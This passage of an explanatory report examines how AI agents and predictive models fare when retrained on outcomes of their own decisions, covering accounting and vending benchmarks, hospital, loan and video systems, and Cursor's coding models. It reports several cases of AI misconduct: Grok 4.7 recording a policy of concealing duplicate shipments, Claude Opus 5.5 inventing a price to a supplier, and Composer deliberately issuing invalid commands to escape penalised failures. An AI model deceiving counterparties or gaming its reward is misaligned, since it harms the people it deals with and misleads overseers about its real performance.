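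Even an honest reconciliation doesn't check whether transactions were assigned to the right accounts, so an agent could pass a month in AccountingBench and still leave misclassified transactions as precedents for later months. *Can your agent balance these books* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a small demonstration. An agent assigned three simple transactions to accounts, and the accounting software then checked only the ledger's structure, such as whether it balanced.

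### High scores on separate tasks

Penrose's results cover models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared models with 12 junior accountants on four simplified tasks. The accountants averaged about 37 per cent, a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed only in spring 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. Current models would probably begin AccountingBench with fewer errors, and they may be better at tracing a wrong opening balance. But the accounting tests of 2026 don't show whether errors would still accumulate, because their tasks are separate.

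These tests come from companies that sell accounting software or AI services. Barton works for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI projects. Mercor also built a larger test with Ramp, which it describes in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. The software firm DualEntry ranks models in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). *Beyond the AI Hype*, by Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026), compares general-purpose models with the product of their employer, Digits. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had a model prepare a tax return from the books of Kurkiewicz's own company, Vineyard Finance.

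| Vendor test | Work tested | Best result for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor and Ramp | 160 tasks at ten simulated companies | 56.4% of marking criteria (Claude Fable 5) |
| Mercor, with human accountants | Four simplified tasks | 100% (Claude Opus 5) |
| DualEntry | 101 accounting tasks | 84.2% (Grok 4.5) |
| Digits | Accounting tasks, January 2026 | No model above 73% |
| Vineyard Finance | One quarterly tax return, 59 transactions | Net tax within 7 pence (GLM 5.2) |

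Mercor and Ramp freeze each simulated company at the end of a month, so every attempt starts from the same books and a mistake in one task cannot affect another. They measure consistency by running every task eight times. Mercor (2026) reports that even the most consistent model solved only 2.6 per cent of tasks in all eight runs. This is worrying for anyone who wants the same bill coded the same way every month, but it measures variation between fresh starts. An agent with a memory might be more consistent because it could copy its first answer, but if that answer was wrong, it would repeat the mistake.

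In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, DualEntry co-founder Santiago Nestares warns that errors can cascade through financial reports if nobody validates them. This is plausible, but a test of separate tasks can't measure it.

The tax return test comes closest to continuous bookkeeping, because the model entered 59 real transactions into accounting software one after another. But people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything that the invoices and bank records didn't explain. The test also ended after one quarter, before the model had to build on its own closed books. An accurate tax total doesn't prove that the model assigned every transaction to the right account, since a bill can carry the same tax whichever expense account it goes to. Kurkiewicz therefore also checked six details of every transaction and found some errors.

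Hapke and colleagues report that Digits' own system outperformed every general-purpose model, but they compared the products at only one point in time, so their results don't show that any of them improves with use. Ramp promises that its agent remembers a corrected invoice forever, but it hasn't published enough evidence to support this. It would have to follow the same customers over many months, check the codings independently and compare the agent with a baseline whose memory is reset.

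Companies have expected too much from accumulated experience before. Public Accountant describes Bench, an American bookkeeping firm that planned to automate each client request until its system could reconcile accounts by itself. Bench raised $100 million and gained nearly 40,000 customers, but gave up after 13 years and shut its platform in December 2024. The case is only a loose parallel, because Bench planned for engineers, not a learning agent, to build the automations.

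### A simulated year with a vending machine

An agent running a shop is also affected by its past decisions, because the stock it buys this week is what it has to sell next week. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering goods, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got into "meltdown" loops in which they pursued something irrelevant and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) filled up.

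Wrong records can explain only part of this. An agent that forgets an order lacks information but hasn't learned anything false. Misreading a delivery date is an ordinary mistake, and it becomes a bad record only if the agent notes that the goods have arrived and later relies on that note. The loops look more like the effect of a harmful history, because the model keeps reading its own recent messages as it writes new ones. Those messages could mislead it well before the context window is full. Deleting the agent's recent messages partway through a loop would test this explanation.

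Andon Labs, the AI safety company behind the test, later built a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than in the first version.

| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
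|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These results are from September 2026. The best models tended to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline seen in AccountingBench. They still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned.

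Steady performance isn't evidence that an agent is learning. An agent that made $40 profit every day would end the year with about $15,000 even if it ran the business no better in December than in January. It may well learn which suppliers are honest, but measuring how much that knowledge adds to profit requires a comparison with an agent whose memory is reset.

One of the newest models also recorded a harmful lesson. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding from suppliers that it had received duplicate shipments. An agent that reads such a note no longer has to decide each time whether to be honest. The final score wouldn't discourage the policy, because free stock increases the bank balance.

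Other dishonesty in these runs didn't come from faulty records. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for each soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price the first had refused. Andon Labs counts false statements as lies only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so more accurate records wouldn't have prevented them. The competing supplier matched the invented price, so a memory that saved successful negotiations as examples would have kept this one, much as the customer-service agent described earlier learned from a high rating for an unjustified refund.

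### Shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It could take notes, search the web, message customers and change prices, according to Willison (*Project Vend*). When an employee questioned giving discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, Claude announced that it would end them but offered them again within days. Claude had reached the right conclusion but failed to act on it, so the problem was not a false record.

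One agent ran a later vending machine, in a newspaper's offices, and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Wall Street Journal reporters also persuaded the AI to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Manipulation like this can work on an agent with no history, but memory could make it last longer if the agent stored a customer's false claim and treated it as fact with the next customer. The San Francisco store, which Andon Labs has an AI run, was also losing money in September 2026, but any new shop can lack customers.

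The latest experiment gave agents even less to learn from. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business received $1,000 and no human help and that all of them lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of about $203 and made 11 sales, while Gemini 4 Neon lost about $256 and made one. Twelve sales in 77 hours are far too few for an agent to learn what customers want, let alone for anyone to measure whether it learned.

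### Learning from posted transactions

A company can control which bookkeeping entries its software learns from. Sage Intacct, an accounting program, predicts the account for a new transaction from past ones. According to its documentation, it learns only from transactions that users have posted to the ledger or submitted for approval. This has an advantage over learning from every draft. If a clerk changes a suggested account before submitting a bill, the program learns from the clerk's choice, and it learns nothing from drafts the clerk abandons.

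But a bill can be submitted for approval without being approved, so a wrong suggestion that a clerk accepts without checking it can still become a precedent.

Approval also catches some kinds of mistake better than others. A manager usually wants to know whether the company received the goods, whether the amount is right and whether it has already paid. Suppose that, of 100 wrong drafts, 40 have the wrong amount and 60 the wrong account, and that managers catch 90 per cent of the wrong amounts but only 20 per cent of the wrong accounts. They stop 48 of the 100 mistakes, but 48 of the 52 they miss are wrong accounts. Since the program is learning to predict accounts, approval stops only 20 per cent of the mistakes that matter to its learning.

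Approval doesn't help with a systematic error that the approver also makes, or with an old entry that was correct until the company changed its policy. Later corrections may not help either, because accountants usually make them in a separate journal entry. If an auditor finds Northgate's £240 trade-fair bill under postage, for example, the new entry moves £240 from postage to marketing. The accounts are then right, but the original bill still carries the postage code. A program that learns from bills and ignores journal entries would keep using that bill as a precedent unless someone also corrected it or excluded it from the program's history.

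## Deployed systems retrained on the results of their own decisions

Hospitals, lenders and online platforms also retrain predictive models on what happened after earlier predictions. A coding assistant can improve within hours by learning which suggestions programmers accept, while a hospital model can get worse because its warnings helped staff prevent the outcomes it predicted.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

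Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn doctors about patients who are likely to develop kidney failure. The hospital has 1,000 patients with an abnormal blood test and 1,000 with a normal one. Without extra treatment, 500 of the first group and 100 of the second would develop kidney failure. The model flags everyone in the first group, doctors treat them all, and only 100 develop kidney failure.

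The hospital then retrains the model on these records. Both groups now show 100 cases per 1,000 patients, so the new model treats the blood test as irrelevant and stops flagging abnormal results. If doctors rely on the new model, the next 1,000 patients with an abnormal test go without the extra treatment, and 500 develop kidney failure.

Every record in this example is accurate, but the records show what happened to patients with a warning, and the hospital needs to know what would happen to a patient without one. Filtering can't help because there are no wrong records to remove, and a larger hospital would only have more records with the same bias. Adding each patient's treatment to the records would help only if some patients with the abnormal test had gone untreated.

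*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder case, in which a higher score leads doctors to give more treatment. A patient's risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. The model's score may settle at 30 per cent, which prompts just enough treatment to bring the risk down to that level. The model is then performatively stable, since its prediction matches the result it produces, but the patient needed more treatment.

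Akhil Vaid and colleagues used records of 130,000 real intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how models' predictions would have affected patients. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of surviving patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. HealthDay reports that the researchers fixed the model's sensitivity at 90 per cent, meaning it had to flag nine in ten of the patients who died. Specificity probably fell because patients who had looked gravely ill now appeared in the records as survivors, so the model had to raise more false alarms to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths.

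One model can also spoil the records that another learns from. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model to predict kidney injury, then trained a new one to predict deaths. The new model's specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that preventing one condition can also prevent a death that would have followed it. A company could see the same effect if one agent chased late payers while another learned to forecast payments from the resulting records. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

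*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the recorded answers themselves can become wrong. If doctors adopt every prediction, a false alarm is recorded as a true case, and the next model learns from it. In simulations of this, which included real intensive-care data, the false-alarm rate kept growing as the model was updated. An agent that saves its own answers as precedents has the same problem. A filter can help here, and Adam and colleagues suggest discarding the cases most likely to be mislabeled.

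Retraining can work well when predictions don't affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit from 2018 to 2023. The model was 83.0 per cent accurate when trained once, on data from 2016 and 2017. Retraining it twice a year raised this to 85.9 per cent, and retraining it four times a year did no better. The simulation used past patients, so the predictions presumably didn't influence whom the hospital admitted.

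Family doctors in Scotland use a score called SPARRA, which estimates a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. They have had access to version 3 since 2012. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4, which its developers built from the health records of about 5.8 million people. If doctors had used version 3 to keep high-risk patients out of hospital, version 4 could underestimate the risk for similar patients. The developers suggest showing doctors whichever score is higher, though this would make the predictions slightly less accurate. They didn't measure how far version 3 had changed the records.

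### Leaving some patients without a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom doctors see no score. These patients receive ordinary care, and the next model learns only from their records. In the kidney example, a holdout set that included 50 patients with the abnormal test would show about 25 cases of kidney failure, clear evidence that the test still matters. However, about 20 of those 25 patients would have avoided kidney failure if the model had flagged them.

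A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. Let $N$ be the number of patients before the next retraining and $n$ the number held out. Each held-out patient suffers an average extra harm $h$. In a simple version of the calculation, each of the others suffers an average harm of $a/n$ from the errors of a model trained on $n$ records. If $n$ is much smaller than $N$, the total harm is about

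$$hn + \frac{aN}{n}$$

which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{aN/h}$. A hospital system with four times as many patients therefore needs to hold out only twice as many.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply a similar calculation to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout set has about 10,300 women, or 2.6 per cent. In a separate simulation, the harm from retraining on treated patients rose steeply over time, while the harm with a holdout set stayed low. Neither result comes from a hospital trial. They argue that a holdout set can be more ethical because it confines the harm to a small group, whereas an inaccurate score affects everyone.

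For invoices, a holdout set would cost much less. A company could send a random 2 per cent of its bills to an accountant who codes them without seeing the agent's suggestions. Comparing the accountant's codes with the agent's would show how often approved drafts are wrong.

### Loans approved at random

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of selective feedback on a lender. This was possible because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the normal way. The random group therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have.

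The random loans gave Monedo a fair test of its models. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on ordinary approvals, then used the random loans to measure the share of bad loans among the applicants it rated safest. The true share was about 24 per cent. Estimates based only on previously approved customers were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

A method that also included the refused applicants reduced the typical error to 1.3 points. It uses an existing model to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, draws random outcomes from those chances, and averages the results over many draws. Even when the estimated chances were quite inaccurate, the method had less error than leaving the refused applicants out.

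Using refused applicants to train a better model was harder. Assuming they would all have defaulted raised the share of bad loans from 23.9 to 31.4 per cent. The best method, which guessed outcomes only for carefully selected applicants, lowered the share from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent. In a simulation where the researchers knew everyone's true outcome, this method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the missing outcomes.

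Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would add about $3 of profit to an average loan of $375, while better testing would add about $29 by helping the lender decide how many people to approve. These estimates assume the lender loses half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Since the researchers used the random loans only for testing, the study doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on them.

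### Videos that would have stayed hidden

Video platforms also get selective feedback, because viewers respond only to the videos they see. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports field experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. In one experiment, the platform ranked videos as usual for some users. For others, it replaced each video's predicted appeal with a random draw from a range of plausible values. The range was wider when predictions from five versions of the model differed more, so a video with uncertain appeal sometimes ranked much higher than usual.

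The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's responses and used both models without further exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model that had learned from the exploratory data, and its advantage kept growing over three months. The paper shows this advantage only in a graph.

An ordinary comparison would have missed this benefit of exploration. Platforms usually train both versions of a system on the same pool of responses, so the exploratory data improves both versions, but only one group of users gets the less certain recommendations. Exploration can then look useless or even harmful. A company comparing two invoice agents that share one memory would have the same problem, because each agent would learn from the other's records.

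In another experiment, Su and colleagues divided both users and videos into two groups. In one group, the platform reserved some places for new or little-watched videos, and stopped helping a video once it had attracted enough positive responses. Over three months, about 50 per cent more videos in that group than in the other went on to become popular without help. Many good videos had apparently stayed obscure only because the platform had no data on them.

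### Learning which code programmers accept

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and sometimes displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train Tab's model on programmers' responses to these suggestions.

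In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. It does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Its training method works properly only on responses to the current version, so Cursor releases each new version quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

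Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the 790 from the new one. So nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. The company measured these gains itself and gave no margin of error.

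Acceptance is an imperfect measure of a suggestion's quality, because a programmer can accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says focusing on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also optimised its Copilot assistant for how much accepted code stays in the file, and reports a 20 per cent increase. An invoice agent could use a similar measure, such as the share of its codings left unchanged by the year-end audit, although the result would take much longer to arrive.

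### A coding agent updated every few hours

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a language model that edits files and runs commands as a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that users' feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It tests each new version before release, and can release one as often as every five hours.

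In a live comparison of model versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor again measured the results itself, and it doesn't say how many users took part or how uncertain the figures are.

Composer also learned to deliberately give its tools invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid command, so these failures did not count against the agent. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A company that left abandoned invoice drafts out of its agent's training data could create the same incentive.

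In a second case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Both problems came from gaps in the feedback, so training on more data of the same kind would only have strengthened the behaviors.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but they expect it to be clearer because users will be judging a finished result. Live feedback is only part of how Cursor improves its agent. Cursor attributes the gains of its later model, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

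### Speed, influence and comparison groups

These systems differ in how quickly they receive outcomes and how much their own decisions affect those outcomes. *Validation is not enough*, an observational study of four deployed hospital systems, found that outcomes usually arrived within hours or days in acute care but took weeks for diagnosis and imaging.

| System | Type of evidence | Time to result | Effect of the decision on the result | Comparison group |
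|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care warnings | Simulation on real data | Hours to days | Treatment can prevent the predicted event | None in the retraining data |
| Scottish admission score | Observation | Up to a year | Doctors may prevent the admission | None |
| Small loans | Analysis of real loans, some approved at random | At least three months | A refused applicant produces no result | 1,967 random approvals |
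| Short videos | Field experiment | Almost immediate | A hidden video gets no response | Separate users and training data |
| Cursor Tab | Company's comparison with its older model | Seconds | A withheld suggestion gets no response | Older model |
| Composer | Company's field experiment | Within an hour | The agent could avoid a verdict by not editing | Users of another version |

Fast feedback alone does not ensure that retraining improves a system. Intensive-care results arrive quickly, but retraining did harm in the simulations because the warnings had changed the outcomes. The video platform received an enormous number of quick responses, but none could show how viewers would have reacted to the videos it hid.

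In code completion, feedback is fast and the system doesn't much affect the result. A programmer usually knows what the next line should do, whatever the model suggests, and can easily reject a bad suggestion. Because mistakes do so little harm, Cursor can also let the model vary its suggestions at random and learn from the responses, which would be much harder to justify in decisions about patients or loans.

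Invoice coding shares one of these advantages, since filing a bill under postage doesn't change which account is correct. But programmers soon have to work with the code they accept, whereas a manager who approves a bill often doesn't check which account it was filed under.

Field evidence on language-model agents appears scarce. Composer's test examined weight updates based on many users' sessions, so it provides little evidence about an agent that learns from its own stored cases. GitHub's trial of memory in Copilot, described earlier, tested stored information, but it measured whether developers accepted the agent's work, not whether the work improved as memories accumulated.
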